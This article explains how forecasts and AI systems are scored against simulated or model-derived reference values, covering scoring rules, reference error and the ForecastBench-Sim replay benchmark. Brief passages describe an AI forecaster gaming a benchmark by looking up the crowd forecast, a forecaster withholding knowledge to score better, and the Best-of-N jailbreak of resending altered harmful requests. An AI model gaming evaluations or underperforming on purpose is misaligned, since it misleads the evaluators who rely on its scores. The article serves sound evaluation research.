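# Simulated and Model-Derived Ground Truth in Evaluating Forecasts and AI Systems

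## Scoring against a reference when the true value cannot be observed

Evaluators score a forecaster or an AI system by comparing its answers with the truth. When nobody can observe the truth, they substitute a value from a simulator, a statistical model or another AI model, and compute the score as if that value were true. Evaluators do this when they test weather models, AI forecasters, safety training and customer-service agents, and their results depend partly on how good the substitute is.

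The impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 is a simple example of a true value that cannot be observed. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest figure the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut the figure to 1.5% the next day and to 0.004% within days, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The asteroid will almost certainly miss, but a miss would not show whether 3.1% was the right figure on 18 February, because a correct 3% forecast ends in a miss 97 times out of 100. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the European agency's peak, on the same day, as 2.8%, and the outcome in 2032 cannot show which agency was closer. If the asteroid misses, a score computed on this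 one event would rank ESA's figure above NASA's, and would rank a forecast of 0% made without looking at any data above both.

A single event that does happen is also weak evidence about whether its forecast probability was right. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave only a 2.3% probability to an outcome that came about in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Events with a true probability of 2.3% occur about once in 43 tries. A run of surprises is better evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts.

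### Why the truth is missing

Some true values cannot be observed, even in principle. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call the probability of an event that occurs only once "fundamentally unknowable". They imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. An observer could not tell from any record of rainfall which world she lives in. Data can reveal only an average over a group, such as the share of 65-year-old women with a history of high blood pressure who die within a year. But any one woman belongs to many such groups, each with its own death rate, and the data do not determine which rate is hers.

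Some forecasts of individual probabilities are still better than others, even when the true probabilities cannot be observed. If two models disagree substantially about many people, Roth and colleagues show how to find a large group for which the models' average predictions also differ. The group's actual average can then be measured, and it will contradict at least one of the models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) sums up the result by describing individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable from data.

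The outcome of a policy that a government did not adopt also cannot be observed. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for using simulated worlds in their benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim*, since no one can observe the real world both with and without the same intervention.

Other true values can be observed, but too late to be useful for scoring. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 had known answers three years later. The next group resolves in 2030, and some of the risks extend to 2100. The early answers cannot substitute for the later ones, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Even ordinary questions can take months or years to resolve. To avoid the wait, evaluators usually ask an AI system about past events while withholding all later information.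 *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which this method can still reveal the answers. For example, a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a system has information that the test is taking place in 2025, it can infer that the question has already been resolved and the answer is no.

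In other evaluations, people could determine the true value of each case, but there are too many cases to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes human evaluation of safety tests as "prohibitively expensive". One attack in that study, Best-of-N, resends slightly altered versions of a harmful request up to 10,000 times to try to get one reply that complies. With 100 test requests, this can produce a million replies from a single model. The researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 replies across the whole study, all of which an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Labelling the others would have spent most of the budget on refusals.

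The remedy depends on why the true value cannot be observed. If better labels are too expensive to collect for every case, an evaluator can pay for them on a small trusted sample and use it to measure how wrong the cheap labels are. If the obstacle is delay, some of the true values will eventually become available. Neither spending more nor waiting longer will produce a better label for the probability of a single event.

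### Kinds of reference value

A *reference value* is the value an evaluation treats as true when scoring. The *reference model* is the simulator, statistical model or AI model that produces it, and the *reference error* is the difference between the reference value and the true value. When the reference error is correlated with the errors of a system under test, it is a *shared error*, and it makes the system's score unfairly good or bad. For example, a student who learned from a faulty textbook gets an unfairly good grade if the teacher's answer key comes from the same textbook.

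| Reference value | What produces it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator replays | Reruns of a simulated world from one saved state, each with new random numbers | The probability of an event in that world |
| Weather reconstructions | A weather model combined with observations | The actual state of the atmosphere at a given place and hour |
| Other forecasts | A crowd of human forecasters or a prediction market | An outcome that nobody knows yet |
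| Automated judges | An AI model or classifier that reads each response and labels it | The label that careful people would give |
| Simulated users | An AI model that plays a customer from written instructions | The people who will use the system |
| Gold evaluators | A model trained on human preferences and then frozen | The true objective, such as what readers like |
| Correctness labels | A measure of text overlap, a comparison of meaning by computer, or an AI judge | Whether an answer is right |

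The most widely used weather reconstruction is ERA5. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), it combines observations with a consistent modelling and data assimilation system, which uses measurements to correct a model's estimate of the atmosphere. Many AI weather models train on ERA5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that one could therefore call a test against ERA5 unfair to physics-based models. The concern is that the AI models may share ERA5's errors.

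When the reference is another forecast, the system under test may be able to look it up. ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasters on real events, scores unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can match this reference by looking up the crowd's number, without forecasting anything.

τ-bench uses simulated users to test customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order, and the agent under test tries to help. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulated users are appealing because the conversations cost less than conversations with people and evaluators can run them automatically in large numbers.

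A gold evaluator can be several steps removed from what it represents. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then froze the model and used its judgments to determine which writing systems had improved. The model was a proxy for votes, which were themselves a proxy for quality, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

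Studies of whether an AI system's confidence matches its accuracy need labels for which answers were right. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) used an AI judge to mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared its labels with those of three people on 100 answers. Simpler methods compare the wording of each answer with that of a reference answer. Many of these methods are sensitive to answer length, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows, and so are many of the confidence measures being tested, which is another source of shared error.

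### Scores and error rates

The standard scores require a known outcome. When the outcome is unknown, a reference value takes its place. The simplest of these scores is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

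Suppose the true probability of rain is 70% and forecasts are graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25. A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theory. Counting right and wrong calls is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. A forecast's *excess score* is its expected score minus that of the reference probability, which in this example equals the true probability. For the Brier score, the excess is the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for both the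 90% and 50% forecasts.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. When a rare event occurs, the logarithmic score can separate forecasters much more than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gave the event 3% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 3.5 and 6.9.

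This weakness of the Brier score can determine which forecaster ranks higher. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare-event question perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers its average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, so it ranks higher with an overall average of about 0.10.

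Forecasts of a quantity such as temperature need a score that covers the whole range of possible values. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or *CRPS*, adds up the Brier score for the event "the temperature is at most x" over every threshold x. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 20 and 24 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 21. At every threshold between 20 and 24, the forecast probability is 0.5 and the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the Brier score is 0.25. Over those four degrees, the CRPS is 4 × 0.25 = 1 degree. A forecast of exactly 22 degrees would also score 1 degree, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast equals its absolute error.

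*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, an event with a forecast probability of 30% should happen in 30% of similar situations (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so it doesn't show whether any single forecast is good, and even an uninformed forecaster can be calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of the cardinals she gave 10% won, rather than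 one in ten. But her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that sorts responses into two classes. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the judge labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it labels negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If that judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, it passes 180 of the right answers and 240 of the 800 wrong ones. The system that wrote the answers then appears to be right 42% of the time instead of 20%.

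### Defining a truth and estimating one

The designer of a simulation can define the true probability of an event as the share of runs in which it occurs when the starting state is fixed and the random numbers vary. For example, if a city-building game is saved at year 20 and replayed 1,000 times from that point with new random numbers, and a plane crashes within three game years in 30 of the replays, the estimated probability of a crash is 3%. The only error comes from the finite number of replays. It is about half a percentage point here and shrinks with more replays. There was no such procedure for the asteroid, and it is not even clear what the "true" probability would have been, since the asteroid was on one particular orbit all along.

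Such a number can be exact but irrelevant to the real world. Lee and colleagues, who score forecasts against replays of this kind, acknowledge that their simulators are simpler than the real world. A forecaster could learn the game's rules for plane crashes without learning anything about aviation.

A weather reconstruction has the opposite weakness. London had an actual temperature at noon on 19 July 2022, during the heatwave that Wessel and colleagues use as an illustration, and that temperature matters to anyone who wants good heat warnings. But the reference value is only an estimate of it, and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* warns that such estimates contain errors because they rely on models and patchy measurements. Replaying the same reconstruction a thousand times would not remove these errors.

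A reference can define the true value or only estimate it, depending on the claim it supports. When a frozen evaluator prefers one writing system to another, its verdict is true by definition as a claim about that evaluator's preferences, but it is only an estimate, and may be wrong, as a claim about which system writes better stories. Raychev and colleagues make only the narrower claim, describing their main ranking as conditional on the evaluator they trained. The same distinction applies to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and concludes that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Claims about how an agent performs with customers need a separate test with people.

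## How reference error changes scores and rankings

Suppose an evaluator grades temperature forecasts against an estimate that is sometimes wrong. Write Y for the true temperature, f for the forecast and e for the reference error, so that the reference value is Y + e. The evaluator wants (f − Y)² but can only compute (f − Y − e)². Expanding the square and averaging over many cases, which E denotes, gives

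measured squared error = E(f − Y)² + E(e²) − 2E[(f − Y)e].

E(f − Y)² is the forecaster's true error. E(e²) depends only on the reference, so it raises every system's score by the same amount. The product (f − Y)e is positive when the forecast and the reference are both too high or both too low. If they often share errors in this way, the average product is positive, and subtracting it makes the forecaster look better than it is.

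Suppose system A has a true squared error of 1.0, system B has 1.2, and the reference has E(e²) = 0.5. A's errors are unrelated to the reference's, so its measured error is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. B shares error with the reference, with E[(f − Y)e] = 0.3, so its measured error is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.1. B therefore looks better by 0.4 even though its true error is 0.2 higher. If the errors average zero, the correlation between B's errors and the reference's is 0.39, but any correlation above 0.13 would be enough to put B ahead.

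In the extreme case, a system that reproduced the reference exactly would have a measured error of 0 and a true error of 0.5. A system that predicted every temperature perfectly would have a measured error of 0.5 and rank below the first system. More test cases would not correct this ranking, because they would only give a more precise estimate of each system's average error against the reference.

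Reference error that affects two systems' scores equally cancels when an evaluator compares them. The measured gap between A and B equals the true gap minus 2E[(f_A − f_B)e], where f_A and f_B are their forecasts and e is the reference's error. Two models that have learned the reference's errors to the same degree can therefore still be ranked correctly against each other, but not against a third model that has not learned them. A reference can be quite inaccurate and still rank systems correctly if its errors average zero given what the forecasters knew. Statisticians call such a reference *conditionally unbiased*.

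A constant bias in the reference fails this condition. If the reference always reads 1 degree too high, an unbiased forecaster whose true squared error is 1.0 gets a measured squared error of 2.0. A second forecaster has the same random errors but also forecasts 0.8 degrees too high on average, so its true squared error is 1.64. Its forecasts average only 0.2 degrees below the biased reference, so its measured squared error is 1.04, lower than the first forecaster's.

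The scoring procedure can also create shared error. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) studies scores that measure how similarly forecasts and outcomes rank. An evaluator ranks each value by comparing it with other observations, and using the same observations to rank both forecasts and outcomes can increase their agreement. In an archive of Beijing air-quality data, this reuse accounted for 91.4% to 94.5% of the expected scores of seven learned forecasts.

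### Which losses preserve the ranking

Economists ran into this problem when they forecast volatility, or how much a share's price is likely to move. The usual target is the variance of a day's return, given what is known beforehand. Nobody can observe that variance, even afterwards, because each day produces only one return. If the expected return is zero, the squared return is a conditionally unbiased reference for the variance, but a very noisy one. A *loss function* turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) identifies which loss functions rank forecasts in the same order against a noisy, conditionally unbiased reference as against the true variance.

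Absolute error can rank a wrong variance forecast above the correct one when squared returns stand in for the true variance. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and squared returns are so skewed that their median is far below their mean. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared return is below about 0.45 on half of all days. A forecast of 1, the true variance, then has an expected absolute error of 0.97 against squared returns, while a forecast of 0.45 has an expected absolute error of 0.86.

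Squared error ranks the two forecasts correctly. Its expected value is 2.0 for the forecast of 1 and 2.3 for the forecast of 0.45. Against the true variance, the forecasts would have scored 0 and 0.3. The noise adds 2.0 to both scores, so the difference between them is still 0.3.

Researchers had often chosen absolute error because they worried that a few extreme days would dominate the squared errors. Patton's 2007 version of the paper examines nine loss functions from the volatility literature. With normal returns, the forecast that scored best ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on the loss. The true variance itself scored best under only two of the nine, squared error and a loss called QLIKE, which is log h + R/h for a forecast h and a reference value R. Patton suggests this explains why earlier studies kept finding that the best volatility model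 changed with the loss function.

Under some technical conditions, a loss preserves rankings if and only if it has the form

L(R, h) = C̃(h) + B(R) + C(h)(R − h),

where C is a decreasing function and C̃ is its antiderivative. B(R) is the same for every forecast, so it cancels in a comparison. Everywhere else, R is only multiplied by something that depends on the forecast. Averaging then replaces R with its mean, which is the true variance, and the noise drops out. Squared error fits this pattern, since (R − h)² = R² − 2hR + h², and so does QLIKE. In absolute error the noise is inside an absolute value, where positive and negative errors need not cancel.

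Two robust losses, which protect the comparison from noise in the reference, can still rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Patton compared two simple models of IBM's volatility over 2,500 trading days. The model that gives recent days more weight scored better under QLIKE, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level when the reference came from returns within the day. A plain 60-day average scored better under squared error, though not significantly. An evaluator using a robust loss therefore still has to decide which mistakes matter most.

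Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, call a loss *ordering robust* if every conditionally unbiased reference preserves the order of two forecasts, and *exactly robust* if every such reference preserves the expected gap between them. They proved that both classes consist of the *Bregman losses*, a family that includes squared error and QLIKE, so a loss that always preserves the order also preserves the expected gap. Preserving the gap matters because if noise shrank a large gap to a tiny one, an evaluator might need far more data to see which forecast is better, even though the better one would still lead on average.

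The theorem also limits what evaluators can compare, because only forecasts of a mean have robust losses. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that for medians and other quantiles, the reference would need the same distribution as the truth, which amounts to having no measurement error. The continuous ranked probability score has the same weakness, since it equals absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

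When forecasts are scored by absolute error, even a small distortion from reference error can mislead. Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated two forecasts with equal expected absolute error against the truth. One was the best possible forecast plus some noise, and the other was always too low. When they added noise with half the variance of the true values to the reference, the forecast that was too low scored better by 0.005. They then got too many false positives when testing for a difference between the forecasts, and the false positives became more frequent as the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000 cases.

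When forecasts give a whole distribution, noise in the reference data can favour those that are too wide. Under a proper score, no forecast can beat the distribution of the data used for checking on average, as *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains, and noisy data have a wider distribution than the truth. Suppose the true temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the thermometer adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 4. The readings then have a standard deviation of 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the distributions are normal, the best-scoring forecast has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a forecaster who correctly gives 3 looks overconfident. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a general tendency for noise to favour more dispersed forecasts, and adds that even a proper score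 may rank forecasts wrongly if the evaluator checks them against references with different amounts of noise.

### Small samples

Patton's guarantee concerns long-run averages, but Wang, An and Zhu (2021) point out in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* that evaluators never have them. On a single day, a large enough error in the reference reverses the comparison even under squared error.

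The chance of a reversal can be high. Suppose the true variance is 1, returns are normal, and the evaluator compares a correct forecast of 1 with a forecast of 0.5. The worse forecast has the smaller error whenever the squared return is below 0.75, the midpoint between the two forecasts, which happens on 61% of days. The correct forecast still has the lower average error in the long run because its advantage is large on volatile days. If the returns are independent, the worse forecast has the lower average error in about 22% of 20-day tests and 3% of 100-day tests.

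Real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies. Bitcoin, for example, lost more than 20% in one day in March 2020. Wang and colleagues, who use Bitcoin as their test case, propose robust references that limit the influence of extreme returns, with a limit that loosens as the sample grows. This adds a little bias but greatly reduces noise. On the Bitcoin data, the ordinary and robust references led to similar conclusions in long samples, and the robust one gave more stable comparisons in short samples.

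A less noisy reference also makes true differences easier to detect. Hoga and Dimitriadis showed this with forecasts of US economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead. In each comparison, the forecast made later should be more accurate, because its makers knew more. But the official growth figures are estimates that statisticians keep revising. For the first quarter of 2008, the first three releases showed growth, while the most recent shows a decline of almost 2.5%. In all 12 comparisons, the most recent figures gave stronger evidence for the later forecast than the first release did.

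Nobody can check directly whether these growth figures are unbiased, because nobody knows true growth. Hoga and Dimitriadis instead tested whether the differences between six versions of the figures were predictable. Only 2 of 75 tests were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. They acknowledge that all six versions could be biased in the same direction, but think this unlikely because the methods differ. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because four of the six are successive releases of one series based on spending, and a fifth combines spending data with income data.

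### Yes/no labels

A thermometer can err in either direction, so its errors may well average zero. But a wrong yes/no label is always too high if the event did not happen and too low if it did. The average label error therefore depends on how likely the event was, which is what the forecasters are trying to predict.

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of non-events that the reference labels as events, and b the false-negative rate, the share of events that it misses. An event with true probability q then receives a positive label with probability

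(1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q.

For a rare event with q = 0.01, a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the expected share of positive labels is 0.0288. Out of 10,000 such questions, the event happens in 100, and the reference labels 90 of those as events. It also labels 198 of the 9,900 non-events as events. More than two thirds of the positive labels are therefore wrong, although the reference labels about 98% of all questions correctly.

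Any forecast between 1% and 4.76%, such as 3%, now beats the true probability of 1% because it is closer to 2.88%. The Brier score is a squared error and already belongs to the robust family. A different loss would not solve the problem, because the labels violate the condition that every robust loss depends on.

False positives and false negatives balance only when q = a/(a + b), which is one in six with these error rates. The labels make rarer events look too common and more frequent events look too rare. For example, an event with a 50% chance gets a positive label 46% of the time. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that a label carries no information when a + b = 1. If a judge flags 30% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones, for instance, the formula gives 0.3 whatever the value of q. When both rates are known and a + b is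 not 1, an evaluator can correct the scores, as a later section explains.

An AI forecasting benchmark could rank a worse forecast above a better one if it used software to decide how each question turned out and the software sometimes made mistakes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, the labels are wrong 2% of the time in each direction, and forecasts are graded with the logarithmic score, where lower is better. With correct labels, a forecast of 0.1% would have an expected score of 0.008 and a forecast of 2% would have 0.024. With the faulty labels, the 0.1% forecast would score 0.146 and the 2% forecast would score 0.102. On questions like this, a system that never went below 2% would rank above one that correctly forecast 0.1%, whether it knew less about rare events or withheld some of what it knew.

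The error rates may also vary from case to case. If the software makes more false positives on questions about obscure companies, a forecaster gains by raising its probabilities on those questions. One overall pair of error rates would not show this.

A reference value that is itself a probability can be too high or too low, so it can be unbiased even for rare events. For an event with a 1% probability, for example, reference values of 0.5% and 1.5% average to the correct value. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues generalised the quadratic score so that evaluators with a suitable proxy can score probability forecasts without waiting for outcomes. In data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, their method was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions.

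### Four types of reference error

The effects below apply to squared error, including the Brier score. Under absolute error, even random noise in the reference can reverse a ranking in the long run.

| Type of error | Example | Level of each score | Gap between systems | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: unrelated to the true value and to the forecasts | An unbiased but noisy thermometer | Rises by E(e²) for every system | Unchanged on average, but harder to detect | Correct in the long run; can reverse in a small sample |
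| Constant bias of size c | A thermometer that always reads 1 degree high | Changes by c² − 2c times the system's own average error | Shifts by 2c times the difference in average errors | Correct if the systems have the same average error; otherwise can reverse in favour of a system with a similar bias |
| Dependent on the case | False positives that outnumber true positives among rare events | Changes by different amounts in different kinds of case | Shifts towards systems whose forecasts are higher where the reference is too high | Can reverse, however large the sample |
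| Shared with one system | A reference model that learned from the same faulty data as the system | Rises by E(e²) for every system, then falls by 2E[(f − Y)e] for the one that shares the error | Shifts by 2E[(f − Y)e] in that system's favour | Reverses if the system is truly worse by less than this amount, however large the sample |

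## Simulated worlds replayed to obtain event probabilities

An evaluator can restart a simulator from the same moment any number of times. ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses these restarts to score AI forecasts against the probability of an event instead of a single outcome. In the November 2026 version, Lee and colleagues run a simulated world up to a chosen moment and save its state as a *snapshot*. One of their simulators is Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 game SimCity, where the snapshot is a city after 20 or 30 game years with no mayor.

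A program then writes a report on the city's population, traffic, crime and pollution, with the history of these figures and a log of past disasters. An AI model reads the report and answers questions, such as whether anyone will sight a tornado in the next three game years. To get the reference probability q, the researchers replay the saved city 1,000 times with new random numbers, which takes less than two minutes on one processor core. If a tornado appears in 120 of the replays, q is 12%. A forecast f of 20% then has an excess score of (f − q)² = (0.20 − 0.12)² = 0.0064.

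The June 2026 version had no such probabilities. Lee and colleagues played each game forward once, hid the result and scored forecasts against it. They proposed repeated replays as a future extension. A single outcome is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of q. If q is 30%, a forecast of 50% scores better than the correct forecast whenever the event happens, although the correct forecast always scores best against q itself.

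A single outcome also doesn't show how good a score could have been. If f is the forecast and q is the event's true probability, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster can reduce only the first term. Of the nine models featured in the June version, GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score on yes/no questions, at 0.220. Without q for each question, nobody could calculate how much of that score was avoidable.

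### The simulators and the results

In Micropolis, the researchers asked 25 yes/no questions about each of 15 cities, at two snapshots and over four periods, for a total of 3,000. They called a question *mid-range* if q was between 5% and 95%, and a *tail* question if q was above 0 but no more than 5%.

FreeCiv is an open-source strategy game modelled on Civilization. The researchers let five computer-controlled civilizations play eight games to turn 60, then replayed each game 1,000 times to turn 210. They asked, for example, whether one civilization would capture a city from another. Some questions included a fact about what had happened by turn 90, such as a civilization losing three cities. For these questions, q is the share of replays in which the event happened, counting only replays where the fact was true.

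Starsim simulates the spread of a disease. Each of its four worlds has 5,000 people and a different rate of transmission. The models forecast how many people would catch the disease between day 20 and day 40 or 60, with no vaccine or with a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. Replaying the same outbreak with and without the campaign gives both outcomes.

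Because the Brier score hardly separates forecasts of rare events, Lee and colleagues scored tail questions with the excess logarithmic score, measured in bits:

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

If q is 1%, the penalty is 0.036 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.446 bits for a forecast of 30%. For quantities, the models gave five percentiles, and the researchers scored them with an approximation of the CRPS, scaled so that they could average scores across different quantities.

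The 24 models range from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable. More capable models generally forecast better. A combined score for all three simulators had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks into one scale. The researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the scores may understate what the models can do. In a small test on 200 FreeCiv questions, more reasoning improved the forecasts of five of seven models, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster that always answered 50%.

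The scores are easier to judge when compared with those of simple forecasts. For a yes/no question, the *base rate* is the average q for the same kind of question in the simulator's other worlds. For a quantity, the *climatological change* forecast adds the changes that occurred in the other worlds to the current value. *Independence* is one of those two forecasts, used without taking the revealed fact or the vaccine into account.

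| Questions | Simple forecast and its score | Best model's score | Models that beat the simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, mid-range | Base rate, 0.071 | 0.043 | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, tail (bits) | Base rate, 0.124 | 0.048 | 16 of 24 |
| Micropolis, quantities | Climatological change, 0.037 | 0.027 | 11 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, mid-range | Base rate, 0.074 | 0.103 | None |
| FreeCiv, tail (bits) | Base rate, 0.268 | 0.151 | 9 of 24 |
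| FreeCiv, quantities | Climatological change, 0.070 | 0.402 | None |
| FreeCiv, with a revealed fact | Independence, 0.064 | 0.089 | None |
| Starsim, no vaccine | Climatological change, 1.68 | 0.227 | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim, with vaccine | Independence, 2.86 | 0.178 | 23 of 23 |

FreeCiv was by far the hardest for the models. On its mid-range questions, their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with q, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the base rate draws on replays of the other seven games, none of which the models had seen. Anyone who had watched a few games would know that most quantities in FreeCiv grow strongly after turn 60.

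The revealed facts did not improve the models' forecasts overall either. When a fact shifted the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they moved them too far or not far enough. Their forecasts changed by 18 points on average, compared with 7 for the true probability.

### Replay noise

If an event has probability q, the standard error of its frequency over 1,000 replays is √(q(1 − q)/1000). For q = 1.5%, the average for the Micropolis tail questions, this is about 0.4 percentage points.

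This noise matters little for most questions. It adds the same amount, q(1 − q)/1000 or at most 0.00025, to every model's expected excess Brier score. The best model's score on Micropolis mid-range questions is more than 150 times larger than that maximum. When Lee and colleagues resampled the Starsim replays and recomputed the combined scores, the correlation with the capabilities index stayed at 0.86, but it ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 when they resampled the models instead.

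A set of 1,000 replays can miss the rarest events entirely. An event with a true probability of 0.1% never occurs in 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of such sets, and one with a true probability of 0.3% never occurs in about 5%. The tail set leaves out questions whose events never occurred, and Micropolis had 826 of these. Some of the events may be impossible, such as a shipwreck in a city with no ships, but others may only be rare. Leaving them out also biases the remaining estimates upward. If an event with a true probability of 0.1% stays in the tail set, its estimated probability averages 0.16%, because the average excludes sets of replays in which it never occurred.

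Reference probabilities are noisier for questions with a revealed fact, because only the replays in which the fact was true can be used. Some of these questions had as few as 100 usable replays, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the probability is 50%. In 174 of the 400 cases, the fact appeared to shift the probability by less than 3 points, and in 152 of those the shift could not be distinguished from zero.

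Extra replays would shrink all these errors but would not add to the benchmark's 27 worlds, which are 15 cities, eight games and four epidemics. The ranking of models does not seem to depend much on which worlds the researchers used. When they split the worlds into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.94.

### Reports that leave things out

Replays start from the complete saved state, but the forecaster sees only a report. The FreeCiv report has about 4,900 tokens and no map. Suppose two saved games produce identical reports, but in one an army is waiting outside a city. The chance that the city falls is 80% in that game and 20% in the other. If the two games are equally likely, the best forecast from the report is 50%. Its excess score is 0.3² = 0.09 in either game, and no forecaster relying on the report could reach zero in both games.

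In general, let m be the average of q over all the saved states that fit a report. The expected excess score is then

(f − m)² + the variance of q among those states.

The variance is the same for every forecaster who reads the report, so it makes them all look worse than they are but on average doesn't change the gaps between them. In the example, a forecast of 30% has an expected excess of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is 0.04 worse than the best possible forecast.

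This unavoidable part is hard to measure, but in Starsim a simple calculation puts an upper limit on how much it can explain. The *SIR equations*, a standard model of epidemics, divide a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. If S people are susceptible and I are infectious in a population of N, about βSI/N people catch the disease each day, where β is the number of daily contacts times the chance of transmission per contact. A tenth of the infectious people recover each day. For the slowest epidemic, the report gives 431 infections so far, 327 people still infectious, six contacts a day and a 3% chance of transmission. The equations then give about 54 new infections and 33 recoveries on the first day, and the same calculation can be repeated for each day up to day 40 or 60.

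Lee and colleagues made the SIR forecast using only numbers from the report, and it came within 2% to 12% of the median replay on every question without a vaccine. It scored 0.414, and only seven of the 24 models beat it, even though it was at a disadvantage because it gives a single number and no range. Better use of the report would therefore have reduced the errors of at least 17 models.

FreeCiv has no equations like these. The base rate shows that a forecaster who knew other games could do better without seeing this game's hidden state, but it doesn't show how well someone could do with only the report. Misreading is unlikely to explain the poor scores. In the June version, Lee and colleagues asked nine models about facts stated in the report, and none had an average Brier score above 0.032.

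### Questions chosen by their true probability

Comparisons between forecasters remain fair under an information gap only if the evaluator does not select questions by q. Suppose half of all worlds have a 1% chance of a flood and half have a 9% chance, and the reports do not reveal which is which. A calibrated forecaster says 5% every time. If the evaluator keeps only the worlds where q is at most 5%, only the 1% worlds remain, and the forecaster's 5% looks five times too high even though she made no mistake.

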